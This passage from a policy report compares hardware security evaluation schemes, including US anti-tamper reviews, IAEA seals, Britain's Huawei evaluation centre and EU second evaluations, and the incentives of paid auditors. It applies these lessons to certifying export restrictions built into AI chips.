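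The office meant to coordinate this had two full-time staff and about $8 million a year. *Defense Acquisitions* (2008), a follow-up GAO audit, reported that it had grown to four staff. There was more training and written advice, but still no binding instruction for the whole department. Four of the five programmes that had reached the stage of choosing protection had trouble judging how much was enough. Intelligence reports on foreign reverse engineering sometimes contradicted each other, and the Defense Intelligence Agency had stopped completing threat assessments for about six months in 2006. One programme assumed that meeting the NSA's hundreds of information security requirements would be enough, but officials told GAO that this was not guaranteed.

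These findings weaken the argument that a government evaluator automatically knows the threat better. The intelligence may exist, but the people choosing the protection need to receive it in time and in a usable form. GAO also did not assess whether the protection was sufficient, so neither audit shows how long any protected weapon would withstand attack by a foreign laboratory. The details of the techniques are usually classified.

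Some of the confusion persisted until at least 2022. *Critical Program Information Identification* (Woods, 2022), a presentation by the Pentagon official responsible for anti-tamper policy, reported industry complaints that decisions on what to protect were often inaccurate and inconsistent. Industry also warned that protecting old technology took money away from new capabilities. The Pentagon was then updating its directive to clarify who was responsible for countering hands-on attacks on equipment outside US control. In August 2026, *DoW Directives*, the official list of the renamed Department of War, still showed the 2015 directive, last changed in December 2020.

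Exports face a further review, which decides whether the United States should release the technology. About 7,000 foreign military sales a year go through it, according to GAO's *Technology Release and Foreign Disclosure* (2026). A committee that reviews stealth technology now also handles anti-tamper. Most sales follow an earlier decision and go through without delay, but six of ten organisations in a Pentagon survey had missed review deadlines, partly for lack of staff. Officials cut some reviews for Ukraine from about a year to weeks by working overtime and putting other cases aside. The Pentagon had completed 26 of 33 planned reforms by May 2026. GAO did not measure the time spent on anti-tamper alone, but a regulator that required government approval for each new AI chip would compete for similarly scarce specialists.

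### Seals in other countries' nuclear plants

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that states do not divert nuclear material from civilian use to weapons. Its inspectors cannot stay beside every container, so they leave seals and cameras. The inspected state then has the equipment in its own building for months, with its own engineers and no outsiders present. It cannot secretly remove a seal, as a smuggler can with a chip, but it has time to study one.

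A seal provides tamper evidence, so it does not have to keep anyone out. To apply the IAEA's traditional metal seal, an inspector runs a wire through a container's fastening and joins the ends inside a small cap. Technicians have already recorded the unique marks on the inside of the cap. An inspector later removes the seal and sends it back for comparison with that record. Other seals use a loop of optical fibre, and electronic versions log each opening.

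National laboratories, including Sandia and Los Alamos in the United States, assess such equipment for vulnerabilities. The assessors should not be the people who designed it. They study the design, practise on samples and try to open and restore the seal, or replace it, without leaving signs an inspector would notice. They also examine how inspectors store, install and check it, because a good seal is worthless if someone can swap it before use or alter the record of its marks. Detailed results normally stay confidential so that attackers can't use them as instructions.

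By the mid-2000s, a Los Alamos team under Roger Johnston had studied more than 200 kinds of seal, most of them commercial and some relevant to nuclear safeguards. A practised person could defeat most of the seals within minutes using cheap, widely available tools. Expensive or electronic seals were not reliably better. The team found that simple changes often helped, such as training inspectors to look for particular signs of attack.

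Those times leave out the work of inventing and rehearsing an attack, so they correspond to the "exploitation" part of a smartcard score. They also don't give a failure rate for the IAEA, which handles and checks its seals more carefully than a typical shipping company does. They do show that a maker's "tamper-proof" claim means little until someone skilled has tried to defeat the seal.

### How inspection makes up for weak seals

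Imperfect seals can still be useful if a state has to defeat many of them. Suppose inspectors detect only one in five attacks that appear to succeed, and a state must open 20 sealed containers to get the material it wants. If each attack's chance of detection is independent of the others, the state's chance of escaping notice every time is 0.8²⁰, or about 1.2%. The assumption of independence is a weak point, as it is with CSfC's two layers, because a state that has perfected one technique may get through all 20 seals as easily as the first.

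The IAEA therefore combines methods. At some sites it uses two kinds of seal, or a seal and a camera, chosen so that one form of tampering should not defeat both. Inspectors also count containers and measure the material inside. If a seal is broken or doubtful, they can measure the contents again. The seal mainly saves them from repeating all the measurements at every visit, and it also means the state must account for any opening.

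The agency bases the timing of its checks on how long a state would need to turn diverted material into part of a weapon. It has traditionally aimed to detect a diversion within about one month for separated plutonium or highly enriched uranium, three months for spent fuel and a year for low-enriched uranium. When material needs more processing, inspectors have more time to notice the diversion and other governments have more time to react.

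By the same reasoning, how strong a chip's protection must be depends on how quickly someone would detect tampering. If an enclosure takes six months to open without destroying the key, and someone would notice the attempt within three, the owner can expect to be questioned before getting the key out. This deters the owner only if inspectors can recognise a partly opened chip and the owner fears the consequences. It doesn't deter a smuggler whose chips nobody can find, so in that case the enclosure has to last for as long as the chip is worth restricting.

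## Evaluation across borders: Britain's Huawei centre and the EU's second national evaluation

Many British phone and broadband networks used equipment from Huawei, a Chinese company, and British officials did not want to rely on its word that the equipment was safe. In 2010 Huawei agreed to pay for a centre in England where security-cleared experts could examine its products and code. EU states face a milder version of Britain's problem when they share secrets, because each must trust encryption equipment made by another member's companies.

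### A laboratory that the vendor owned

The Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) opened in Banbury, Oxfordshire, in November 2010. According to the *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) Oversight Board 1st Annual Report 2015*, Huawei owned and "fully funded" the centre, but the centre's first duty was to meet the requirements of GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency.

Members of Parliament doubted that this could work. The UK National Security Adviser's *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre* (2013) records that Parliament's intelligence committee wanted GCHQ to employ the centre's staff, or at least wanted stronger oversight. The adviser chose stronger oversight and concluded that the existing centre was the best way to keep complete access to Huawei's products, code and engineers.

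The government created the Oversight Board in early 2014. Its chair was GCHQ's head of cyber security, who later ran the agency's new public arm, the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC). A Huawei executive was deputy chair, and the other members came from government departments, network operators, Huawei and the centre itself. The board worked by consensus, but when members disagreed, GCHQ could make the decision.

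Several rules limited Huawei's influence over the work:

- Staff needed the same level of security clearance as members of the intelligence services. New recruits worked under escort until they had it, which typically took six months.
- The NCSC decided which products mattered to national security and approved the yearly programme of evaluations.
- Huawei had to deliver source code within 30 days of a request and hardware within 12 weeks.
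- The centre sent its findings to the NCSC, the affected operators and Huawei at the same time. It could delay the details to Huawei if a flaw was of national significance, and did so in 2019.
- The accounting firm Ernst & Young audited the centre's independence every year, at the government's expense.

Huawei still had some influence over the centre's staff. The first audit found that Huawei's British management had been setting their bonuses, and that the centre's managers learned the amounts only afterwards. GCHQ chaired the panel that chose a new director in 2014, but Huawei's security chief sat on it and the company ratified the appointment. The board rated the weaknesses the auditors found as low risk. The audit covered matters such as budgets, personnel, procurement and Huawei's cooperation, and left GCHQ to judge the quality of the technical work.

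### Staff and output

The centre had 21 staff in 2013 and 25 a year later. Recruitment was hard because candidates had to be British nationals with scarce skills who could get the clearance and were willing to work in Banbury. Some resigned when they saw the security questionnaire. In 2017 three recruits failed the clearance process after starting work.

The centre tested products on their own and also carried out "solution" evaluations, which looked at several products together as an operator used them.

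| Year | Staff at year end | Product evaluations | Solution evaluations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2014 | 25 | 5 | 4 |
| 2017 | Not given | 27 | 3 |
| 2018 | 38 | 39 | 3 |
| 2019 | 39 | 42 | 4 |
| 2020 | 39 | 24 | 5 |

The centre completed about 1.1 evaluations per member of staff in 2018, up from less than 0.4 in 2014. The products varied too much for this to be a good measure of efficiency, but the centre had also written tools to search Huawei's code automatically. It was meeting the NCSC's target of evaluating every relevant product at least once every two years. Output fell in 2020 because of the pandemic, as staff could do the most sensitive work only inside the secure building.

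The centre's budget for 2018 was 60% higher than for 2017, although some of the increase paid for a move to larger premises. Even with this budget, it examined only one company's products for one country. A regulator that wanted to examine several AI chip makers this closely would probably need more than 40 people, and they would need to know hardware as well as software.

In 2019 Britain's four mobile operators were using five versions of Huawei's 5G base station, and the centre had to analyse each one, which added to its work. Huawei claimed that the versions came from a single global product line but had provided no evidence for this, according to the *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) Oversight Board Annual Report 2020* (2020). If an AI chip maker gave each large customer different firmware, evaluators would face the same problem.

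### From sufficient to limited assurance

The HCSEC Oversight Board was satisfied for its first three years. Its *Huawei cyber security evaluation centre* (2017) concluded that the centre had met its obligation to provide assurance that any risks to national security "have been sufficiently mitigated". But in July 2018, the board's *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) Oversight Board Annual Report 2018* (2018) offered "only limited assurance", mainly because the centre could not match the code it had read to the software running in British networks.

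Programmers write readable source code, which a compiler and other programs turn into a binary, the file of instructions that the equipment runs. Evaluators who find no flaws in the source code learn little about the equipment if its binary was built from different code. So they build their own binary from the source code and compare it with the vendor's. The board called a match "binary equivalence", which allowed differences between the two files if evaluators could explain them.

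Huawei's products failed this test at an early stage. The company first sent the centre only part of the relevant source code. In 2017, three months before the deadline, it resent the code in full, and every new package contained more code than the old one. But Huawei's own engineers could not get the same result when they built the same product twice. After a lot of work on four trial products, they and the centre achieved a repeatable build for one, a device for broadband networks. The board expected all products to reach that point by mid-2020.

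A year later, no British operator had been able to install that one version, because it depended on software that their networks did not have. The centre had not finished checking the other three. According to the *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) Oversight Board Annual Report 2019* (2019), the computers on which Huawei built its software contained leftovers from earlier builds, and some of its tools could produce different results from the same code. The centre and the NCSC doubted that continuing product by product was worthwhile, and thought Huawei should redesign the whole process.

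By the end of 2019 the centre had verified eight builds. The NCSC still did not expect this to last, because each match came from a special project when it should have been a by-product of ordinary engineering.

Evaluators of an AI chip's firmware would have to do the same check. If they can reproduce the approved firmware exactly, a regulator can also record its digital fingerprint and compare it with the one each chip reports through attestation. This works only while the device key is safe, and a merely "equivalent" build would have a different fingerprint. The silicon is harder to check because it can't be recompiled, so evaluators who had read the design files would need to take sample chips apart and compare the circuits with the design.

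### What the engineers had left in the code

Even when a binary matches its source code, both can be of poor quality. The 2019 report is best known for the centre's comparison of two major versions of the software in Huawei's 4G base station, the later of which was supposed to include the company's improvements.

The older version contained 70 complete copies of the OpenSSL library, from four releases, and 304 partial copies. When someone discovers a flaw in the library, each copy has to be fixed separately. The newer version was better, with only six complete copies and 17 partial ones, but it appeared to contain code with ten publicly known OpenSSL flaws, some dating back to 2006.

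The centre also counted how often the software on one circuit board, which handled untrusted data from outside, used unsafe functions for copying data in memory. These functions do not check whether the data fits, so an attacker who sends too much may be able to overwrite something important. Huawei's own rules required safe versions, but about 11% of the direct calls to the main family of copying functions were to unsafe ones, as were 22% of those to functions that copy text. In some places a programmer had redefined a safe function's name so that it called the unsafe one, which made the code appear to follow the rules. The HCSEC Oversight Board suspected that some developers were hiding bad practice instead of fixing it.

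Another problem was that many products used an old operating system from an outside supplier. All programs running on it shared the same memory, so a flaw in one could compromise the rest. The supplier was due to end normal support in 2020, years before some of the products would go out of service.

In 2018 the centre reported several hundred vulnerabilities and other issues to operators. The NCSC blamed the defects on poor engineering and did not believe that Chinese state interference had caused them, but many kinds of attacker could exploit them. The board said that "limited assurance" was a judgement about whether Britain could manage the risks in the long term, and did not mean that networks had become more vulnerable since the previous year. Operators had other defences, and they now knew more about the equipment's faults.

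These findings are good evidence that an evaluator paid by the vendor is not always lenient. Unlike vendors under the American laboratory scheme, Huawei could not switch to another evaluator, and officials decided what the centre examined and who read the results. The board, including Huawei's representatives, agreed unanimously to the critical reports.

The timing is less reassuring. Officials first demanded better control of Huawei's code and build tools in 2010, and in 2016 the centre described many of the problems reported later, in a report that Huawei rejected. The board still gave a favourable verdict in 2017. The public reports do not show whether it was waiting for firmer evidence or was slow to deliver bad news because it worked by consensus with Huawei.

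### What the centre could not do

The centre could find faults, but it had no power to change how Huawei wrote software. In September 2018 the HCSEC Oversight Board asked the company for a credible plan to repair a single product, the 4G base station. Huawei missed the first deadline and got another week. The document it produced mostly described its existing processes and what they were meant to achieve. After four more weeks, the NCSC saw no real progress. Huawei also promised to spend $2 billion over five years on transforming its engineering, which the board described as a proposed budget for "as yet unspecified activities".

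The HCSEC Oversight Board also could not tell operators what to buy. One operator had installed a text-messaging system despite problems the centre had found, expecting to move to a version the centre could evaluate. It had not done so by the time of the board's 2018 report.

Pressure worked better on individual faults. In 2019 the centre found critical flaws in broadband equipment. Huawei's first repair introduced another major problem, so the NCSC made it rewrite the code. Replacing the old operating system was slower, and took 18 months to begin. By the end of 2019 Huawei and the operators had updated or replaced 17% of the affected circuit boards. They dealt with another 35% in 2020, and 23% reached the end of their supported life, leaving a quarter still to be dealt with. The *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) Oversight Board Annual Report 2021* (2021) praised this progress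 and said that Huawei had fixed all the vulnerabilities the centre reported in 2020, but it also reported "no overall improvement" in the quality of the company's software that year.

A regulator of AI chips would have a stronger position than Britain had if it could refuse an export licence until the manufacturer repaired a fault. British operators had already installed Huawei's equipment across the country, and some repairs required replacing hardware on site.

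### Huawei's reply

Huawei (2019) overstated the 2019 report's findings when it responded that they confirmed there were no back doors in its equipment. The NCSC had said only that it did not attribute the defects it had found to the Chinese state. While the centre could not match most binaries to their source code, it could not rule out that the binaries contained something else. An accidental flaw can also be as useful to an intelligence service as a deliberate one.

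Huawei's *Media Statement Regarding the 2019 HCSEC Oversight Board Report* argued more convincingly that finding so many problems was a sign of the arrangement working properly, as the board had also written. Few other vendors have let a foreign government's experts read their code and then publish what was wrong with it, so nobody can tell from these reports how much worse Huawei's software was than its competitors'.

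### Sanctions, removal and silence

American sanctions did more than the centre's findings to end Huawei's role in British 5G. In May 2019 the United States put Huawei on its Entity List, which restricts exports to listed companies. Huawei began to replace American components, and the centre expected to need much more hardware analysis to be as confident in the redesigned products. When the United States tightened its rules in May 2020, the NCSC concluded that it might no longer be able to provide enough assurance for some of these products. It advised operators to stop buying them, and in July the government announced that Huawei equipment would be removed from 5G networks by the end of 2027.

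As part of Huawei's British subsidiary, the centre was also on the sanctions list, which delayed or prevented its purchases of testing tools. On November 1, 2020, Huawei and the NCSC moved the centre to a separate company, Cyber Security Evaluations Limited, which Huawei still owned indirectly.

Two other incidents that year showed how much the centre's independence relied on paperwork. Huawei's letter delegating control over money and staff to the centre's director expired on December 20, and the company was late to renew it. A contractual matter also limited the NCSC's freedom to choose products for evaluation. The HCSEC Oversight Board gave no details, but wrote that no contract should be able to do this.

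The 2021 report appears to be the last one published. City AM's *Dorries blamed as Huawei watchdog report goes unpublished for two years* repeats a *Telegraph* claim that Nadine Dorries, then the responsible minister, had shelved the next one, while work in Banbury continued. TelcoTitans' *UK government shutters Huawei oversight committee despite continued presence* reports that the government later said the oversight committee's work had ended and "stronger departmental governance arrangements" had replaced it. A 2024 copy of Companies House's *Cyber Security Evaluations Limited* lists the company that holds the centre as still active, but does not show how much evaluation it still does.

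British policy has moved from examining distrusted equipment towards removing it. A legal order of October 2022 set twelve requirements for removing Huawei equipment and services, the last of them due at the end of 2027, according to a minister's answer in Parallel Parliament's *Huawei* (2024). In August 2026 the government proposed similar powers for energy, transport, health and other sectors. Ministers could use them without publicly naming the vendor (Martin, 2026, *UK government seeks powers to secretly block risky tech suppliers*). Excluding a vendor takes far fewer engineers than evaluating its equipment, but it gives outsiders no technical findings to check.

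### A second evaluation in the EU

EU governments accept one another's certificates for ordinary commercial products, including smartcard chips, but encryption products that protect the EU's own classified information need a second evaluation. Under the Council of the EU's 2013 security rules, one member state's cryptography authority evaluates and approves the product. A qualified authority in another member state, which must not have helped design or manufacture it, then evaluates it again. The level of detail in this second evaluation depends on the highest classification of information that the product will protect.

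A committee of the member states then recommends the product for approval. The Council approves products for information classified SECRET and above, and its Secretary-General approves those for the two lower levels, CONFIDENTIAL and RESTRICTED.

In the second evaluation, a team that starts afresh may find a flaw that the first authority missed, as Germany's agency missed EUCLEAK. The first authority may also have a reason to conceal a flaw, because it wants to help a national company or because its own intelligence service knows how to exploit it. A second state shares those interests less, if at all. American Type 1 certification has no second national evaluation, since the NSA answers only to its own government.

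The committee cannot recommend a product until the second authority's evaluation succeeds, so approval takes longer unless the two evaluations overlap. Only a few member states have qualified authorities, whose specialists also have national products to evaluate. If there is an urgent operational need, the Council or the Secretary-General can waive the usual requirements and grant an interim approval for a limited period. Member states can also use nationally approved products for the two lower levels within their own systems, without a second evaluation.

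NATO relies on a common evaluator instead. Its security and evaluation agency, SECAN, examines cryptographic equipment for the higher classifications on behalf of the alliance's Military Committee, while national authorities can approve products for the lowest level, NATO RESTRICTED. Members therefore don't have to find a second state to evaluate each product, but they all have to trust the same agency, which is based in the United States, and wait in the same queue.

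Applied to AI chips, the EU's rule would bar the United States from acting as second evaluator of a chip designed there, and would bar Taiwan if the chip was made in Taiwan. France or Germany could do the second evaluation, since both have experience with secure chips. Their agreement with the first evaluation might reassure other American allies that a location check contained no hidden functions.

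It would probably not satisfy China, whose authorities have already questioned the security of Nvidia's processors. China might ask for a centre like the one in Banbury, with its own experts reading the code. Huawei could give Britain its code because Britain wanted the equipment to be secure, but a state that wants to remove a chip's restrictions would learn from the same documents where to attack them. The manufacturer could lower this risk by designing the chip so that only its keys have to stay secret, but evaluators would have to test it assuming that the attacker had read everything else.

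## The schemes compared on depth, expertise, speed and cost

Huawei funded the centre in Banbury, but the centre was not lenient, so payment by the vendor evidently does more harm in some arrangements than in others. The table compares the main schemes. "Secret" means that the responsible body withholds the information, and "no figure" means that no reliable figure is public.

| Scheme | Who tests; who pays | Access and depth of attack | Staff | Time and cost | Known misses | Who relies on it |
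|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Type 1 | NSA; sponsoring agency or vendor pays for development | Design, from the first requirements on; depth secret | No figure | 18 months to 2 years, including development; cost: no figure | None public | US government |
| Orange Book, 1984 to late 1990s | NSA staff, without a fee; vendor pays its own expenses | Internal design; little attack testing | Teams of about five | About a year after the readiness review; perhaps $2.5 million at B1 | Not counted | US agencies |
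| Common Criteria in the US, 2006 | Private laboratory; vendor | Design documents; at level 4, a search for obvious weaknesses | Ten laboratories, too few validators | Up to 25 months and $350,000 at levels 2 to 4 | Not counted | US agencies, 22 member countries |
| CSfC | Private laboratories test products, NSA tests general designs; vendors pay the laboratories | Risk assessments secret | No figure | Up to 180 days per product, then registration; cost: no figure | None public | US agencies with classified data |
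| FIPS 140 | Private laboratory; vendor | Documents and source code; mostly checks against a list | About 15 government reviewers | 18 to 30 months; $200,000 or more | ROCA, Dual_EC_DRBG | US agencies |
| Secure chips at AVA_VAN.5 | Private laboratory; vendor | Source code and special samples; about three person-months of attacks | No figure | Total time: no figure; attack work roughly €90,000 | ROCA, EUCLEAK | Passport offices and other buyers across the EU |
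| US anti-tamper | Evaluators independent of the weapon programme; the programme | Design, from the concept on; depth secret | Four in the coordinating office in 2008 | Up to five years and $87 million in one programme, including the protection itself | Secret | US forces, export officials |
| Huawei centre | Security-cleared staff; Huawei | Source code and hardware; several hundred issues in 2018 | 39 | 42 product evaluations in 2019; budget: no figure | None public | British government, network operators |
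| EU second evaluation | Authorities of two member states; payer: no figure | More detail for higher classifications | No figure | No figure | None public | EU institutions, member states |

The table can't show whether government evaluation or commercial certification involves deeper testing, because the NSA and the Pentagon keep their attack testing secret. The common belief that they test more deeply than any laboratory may well be right, but it is based on their reputation and access to intelligence. How deeply private laboratories test depends on what the rules require. Laboratories spend months attacking secure chips under European rules, while FIPS 140 laboratories mostly work through a checklist.

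Expertise is nearly as hard to compare. ENISA publishes what smartcard evaluators must know and what equipment they must own, but there is little public information about Type 1 evaluators. Government evaluators' clearest advantage is their knowledge of unpublished attacks, though some of that knowledge can be shared outside government, since the NSA lets cleared CSfC integrators read classified risk assessments.

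The figures are a better guide to throughput. FIPS 140 reviewers have recently completed about 17 or 18 modules each per year, compared with about 1.1 evaluations per person at the Huawei centre. Part of this gap arises because a large phone network product takes far more work to evaluate than a small cryptographic module. Most of it, though, must come from the division of labour, because an official who reads a laboratory's report can handle many more products than one who does the testing. This is the best argument for using laboratories when a government has few experts, although its reviewers then see much less of each product.

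The schemes cannot be ranked on cost because the figures cover different things. The €90,000 for secure chips covers only the attack work, while the $2.5 million for an Orange Book evaluation covers only the vendor's expenses. Nobody has published both costs for the same product.

### Why known failures cannot rank the schemes

The column of known misses lists two famous failures for secure chips and none for Type 1, but these counts are not a reliable way to compare the schemes. A miss becomes known only if evaluators overlook a flaw, somebody else finds it, and the finder publishes it. The last two steps are much more likely under some schemes than others.

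The number of published flaws does not show which scheme overlooks fewer. Suppose commercial evaluators overlook 10 flaws in a product line, and outsiders find and publish four of them. Government evaluators overlook 40 flaws in classified equipment, and one becomes public. The commercial scheme then looks four times worse, although it missed a quarter as many flaws. But the government evaluators could just as easily have overlooked only two flaws, fewer than the commercial evaluators, and the public count would still be one.

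Anyone can buy a YubiKey and spend two years studying it, as Thomas Roche did. The US government tracks each Type 1 encryptor, so a researcher can't legally get one to take apart. A soldier or engineer who notices a flaw in one would normally have to report it in secret, and a foreign intelligence service that finds a flaw has good reason not to disclose it.

Commercial products are more open, but not completely. In *Security Certification in Payment Card Industry*, Rahaman, Wang and Yao (2020) tested companies that certify online shops, but withheld the companies' names because some of them forbid customers to publish test results. In *How Certification Systems Fail*, Murdoch, Bond and Anderson (2012) could not find out which laboratory had evaluated the Ingenico i3300, one of the payment terminals Cambridge researchers had defeated.

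The Orange Book programme helps separate the effect of secrecy from that of the evaluator, because NSA staff evaluated ordinary commercial systems that outsiders could buy and attack. The programme's reputation is correspondingly mixed. At a National Academies workshop, one panellist recalled that after the NSA had approved systems at C2, "people thought that it meant something, but it didn't." This is one person's opinion, but the kind of failure it describes would probably have stayed hidden if the products had been classified.

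A fair comparison would need a second team to attack a random sample of products from each scheme, with the same time and access for each. No government has published such a test.

### When leniency pays

Without a reliable count of failures, the next best guide is what each evaluator stands to gain or lose. A laboratory that fails a product may lose the client. One that passes a flawed product may lose its licence if somebody finds out. Leniency pays when

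*qF* > *pL*

where *F* is the profit the laboratory expects from the client's future work, *q* is the chance that failing the product drives the client away, *p* is the chance that somebody traces the flaw back to the laboratory, and *L* is what the laboratory then loses.

In an invented example, the client's future work is worth $400,000 in profit, and there is a 50% chance that the client leaves after a bad report, so strictness costs the laboratory $200,000 on average. The laboratory has a 2% chance of being caught if it is lenient, and losing its licence would cost $5 million, so leniency costs $100,000 on average. A laboratory that cared only about money would pass the product unless the chance of being caught rose above 4%.

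Suppose the official body sends one product in five to a second laboratory, which has a 50% chance of finding the flaw. This would catch the first laboratory 10% of the time. Combined with the existing 2% chance of being caught, it raises the total to 11.8% (1 − 0.98 × 0.90) and the expected penalty to $590,000. Alternatively, the body could pool the vendors' fees and assign laboratories at random. A vendor could then not dismiss a strict laboratory or reward a lenient one, so *q* would fall to zero.

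| Arrangement | Average cost of strictness | Average cost of leniency | What pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vendor chooses and pays | $200,000 | $100,000 | Leniency |
| Vendor chooses and pays; second laboratory re-tests 20% | $200,000 | $590,000 | Strictness |
| The same, but only one in ten laboratories caught loses its licence | $200,000 | $59,000 | Leniency |
| Random assignment and pooled fees | None | $100,000 | Strictness |
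| Random assignment, pooled fees and re-tests | None | $590,000 | Strictness |

The third row may be the most realistic. Murdoch and colleagues knew of no laboratory that had ever lost its licence under FIPS 140 or the Common Criteria, and reported that laboratories with high standards complained of losing business. They wrote this in 2012, and strict laboratories have an interest in making that complaint. But finding more mistakes changes little if officials never impose the penalty.

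Random assignment and pooled fees remove a laboratory's reason to please the vendor, but a laboratory paid a fixed fee could still gain by doing less work. If skipping the hardest tests saved it $150,000, an expected penalty of $100,000 would not deter it, but one of $590,000 would. Re-testing is therefore necessary even when the vendor has no influence over the laboratory.

Re-testing is much less effective for obscure flaws. If the second laboratory has only a 5% chance of finding the flaw, the first laboratory's total chance of being caught is about 3%, and its expected penalty is $149,000, slightly less than it saves by skipping the tests. EUCLEAK, which some 80 evaluations missed, was probably such a flaw. Better incentives make a laboratory more willing to search, but its evaluators also need the expertise to find these flaws.

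The model also leaves out professional pride, the laboratory's reputation among careful customers, and the government reviewers who read its reports, all of which favour strictness. Some vendors also want a hard test, because a flaw discovered after sale would be expensive. This gives the maker of a bank card chip a reason to choose a good laboratory, but the maker of an AI chip has less reason to, because its customers lose nothing when somebody defeats a location check.

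Lawmakers have considered taking the choice of laboratory away from vendors. David Wagner, a computer scientist, told a U.S. House hearing in 2007 that letting voting-machine vendors choose and pay their laboratories created a "perverse incentive". He proposed that the federal election commission collect the fees and hire the laboratories itself, and a bill then before Congress contained the same idea.

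### The pollution auditors of Gujarat

The best evidence that such changes work comes from pollution control. In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories with high pollution potential had to choose and pay private auditors to measure their emissions three times a year and report to the state regulator. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports a two-year test of a different arrangement, which the researchers ran with the regulator.

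They took all 473 eligible plants around Gujarat's two largest cities and assigned about half at random to the new system. It had four parts:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- A central pool paid the auditor a fixed 45,000 rupees, about $900, compared with an average of 24,000 rupees in the ordinary market.
- Engineers from independent colleges repeated a random 20% of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks and without warning the plant.
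- In the second year, the most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, while the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

Towards the end, the engineers also repeated readings at a sample of plants under the old system, so the researchers could compare the auditors' reports with independent measurements in both groups.

Audit reports under the old system were unreliable. For particulates, a major air pollutant, auditors reported only 7% of plants above the legal limit, while repeat measurements put 59% above it. Nearly three quarters of the auditors' readings fell just below the limit, which made the plants look compliant but not suspiciously clean. Across all the pollutants, auditors falsely reported about 29% of readings as compliant.

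Under the new system, that share fell by 23 percentage points, or about 80%. Some auditing firms worked under both systems at the same time and reported higher pollution when the pool paid them, so the drop was not simply due to better auditors joining. The plants also polluted less, by 0.21 standard deviations on average, presumably because they expected the regulator to learn the truth. The largest reductions were at the dirtiest plants.

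The experiment cannot show which of the four parts mattered most, because every plant in the new system got all of them. Duflo and colleagues found some non-experimental evidence that the accuracy bonus helped in the second year. They also argue that the parts depend on one another. Auditors who are paid more but not re-tested could still take side payments, and re-testing without random assignment still gives auditors a reason to build a reputation for leniency.

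The analogy is weakest when it comes to checking results. A second engineer with the same instrument can repeat a pollution reading and expect a similar number, but a second laboratory that also fails to extract a chip's key has not shown that the first searched well, since both may have missed the same attack. The Gujarat reform mostly stopped auditors from inventing numbers. Some security laboratories may invent results too, but honest evaluators can also miss attacks, which is a different problem.

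Random assignment would also be harder, because only a few laboratories can attack an advanced chip, whereas Gujarat had dozens of auditing firms with similar skills. A manufacturer would object to giving its design to a company it hadn't chosen, particularly one that also works for a competitor. Gujarat had more misconduct to remove, because its regulator mostly treated the audits as a formality, while official reviewers read every report from a security laboratory. An 80% reduction would therefore be too optimistic a forecast for security laboratories.

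In Gujarat, the market price of an audit was below the cost of taking the required samples, which was a sign that many auditors weren't taking them. A certification body could likewise compare its laboratories' prices with the cost of the required work. If the rules call for three person-months of attacks and a laboratory quotes a price that would pay for only one, the body should ask how the laboratory plans to do the work.

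### Evidence from security laboratories

Nobody has run a similar experiment on hardware laboratories. In the closest published test, Rahaman and colleagues built an online shop with 35 deliberate security flaws, 29 of which a remote scan could detect, and ordered scans from six companies that certify shops for handling payment cards. The shop pays the scanning company, as a hardware vendor pays a laboratory.

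The best scanner detected 21 of the 29 flaws and the worst only seven. The researchers fixed only what each company required and ordered another scan. All six companies then certified the shop, though between seven and 25 of the flaws remained. The scanners had missed most of these, but some companies issued the certificate despite serious flaws listed in their own scans, such as a database exposed to the internet.

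The payment card industry had approved four of the six companies, and approval requires passing a practical test. Their scanners found 16 to 21 flaws, so a company can pass the test and still miss many flaws in ordinary work. But these scans were automated, with no human evaluator, and cost as little as $250 a year. They show that paid certifiers can be careless and lenient, but they are weak evidence of how often a smartcard laboratory is either.

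France has better evidence on hardware. Its cybersecurity agency, ANSSI, regularly sets its licensed laboratories practical challenges. *Inter-CESTI* (2020), a paper by the agency and the laboratories, describes one from 2019 in which all ten laboratories attacked the same encrypted storage device. ANSSI gave software specialists mostly hardware tasks and hardware specialists more software tasks. The laboratories received the source code, a locked device like the ones users would have, and an unlocked one for experiments.

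All ten laboratories carried out successful attacks, including outside their usual fields. They found no single attack that would give a thief the user's data, but they found several partial attacks that might do so in combination. According to ANSSI's *Inter-CESTI* (2020), the slides that accompanied the paper, the inexpensive equipment used would not be enough against better-protected products such as bank cards. The laboratories also knew ANSSI was watching, so the challenge measured their ability more than their usual work for paying clients.

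ANSSI gave the laboratories different tasks, so the results don't show how often a laboratory misses something. Giving two of them the same task would allow an estimate. If one finds 12 flaws, the other finds ten, and six are the same, then the second laboratory found half of the flaws that the first one found. If it also found half of all the flaws, there are about 20 in total. The two found 16 between them, so both missed about four. The true number is probably higher, because both laboratories tend to find the easy flaws, which makes them look more thorough than they are.

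### What can go wrong with a government evaluator

A government agency has no client to lose, so *q* is zero. But if its work is secret, *p* is also close to zero. If an NSA evaluator skips a difficult test, for example, the public is unlikely to find out. Supervisors can check the work, and the agency has a strong reason to be careful with Type 1 equipment because its own side suffers if an enemy reads its messages. But outsiders cannot confirm that these internal checks are effective.

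Outsiders may also suspect the agency of leaving a flaw in place for its own spying, as in the Dual_EC_DRBG affair. In the model, the flaw's value to the agency belongs on the same side of the inequality as a laboratory's future fees. A US agency evaluating a restriction on foreign owners' chips would have more closely aligned interests, because it would want the restriction to hold. But it might be less eager to report a separate flaw that let it read what those chips were processing.

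Like secrecy, dependence on a product can divide a government's loyalties, making it as unwilling to fail the product as a laboratory that depends on the vendor. Wagner told the House hearing that the federal election commission was reluctant to investigate complaints about voting machines that an earlier scheme had certified. A finding that the machines broke the rules would have left local officials without approved equipment shortly before an election. Officials who wanted a domestic chip maker to keep its export sales might be similarly reluctant to fail its chips.

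A more ordinary weakness is small staffs, both among NIAP's validators and among the Huawei centre's cleared specialists. Lawrence Norden of the Brennan Center, a policy institute, told the same hearing that in 2006 the election commission had fewer than 30 employees and a budget of $15 million for all its duties. Government pay probably makes this worse, since people who can break a modern chip can earn more in industry, but the main schemes publish too little about salaries and departures to show how much.

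A laboratory can hire more staff when a queue forms, because each additional product brings in a fee. An agency needs a larger budget first, and until it gets one it has to ration its experts. The NSA and NIAP both did this according to what the government wanted to buy. Under that approach, a product that matters to foreign policy but has no government customer would start at the back of the queue.

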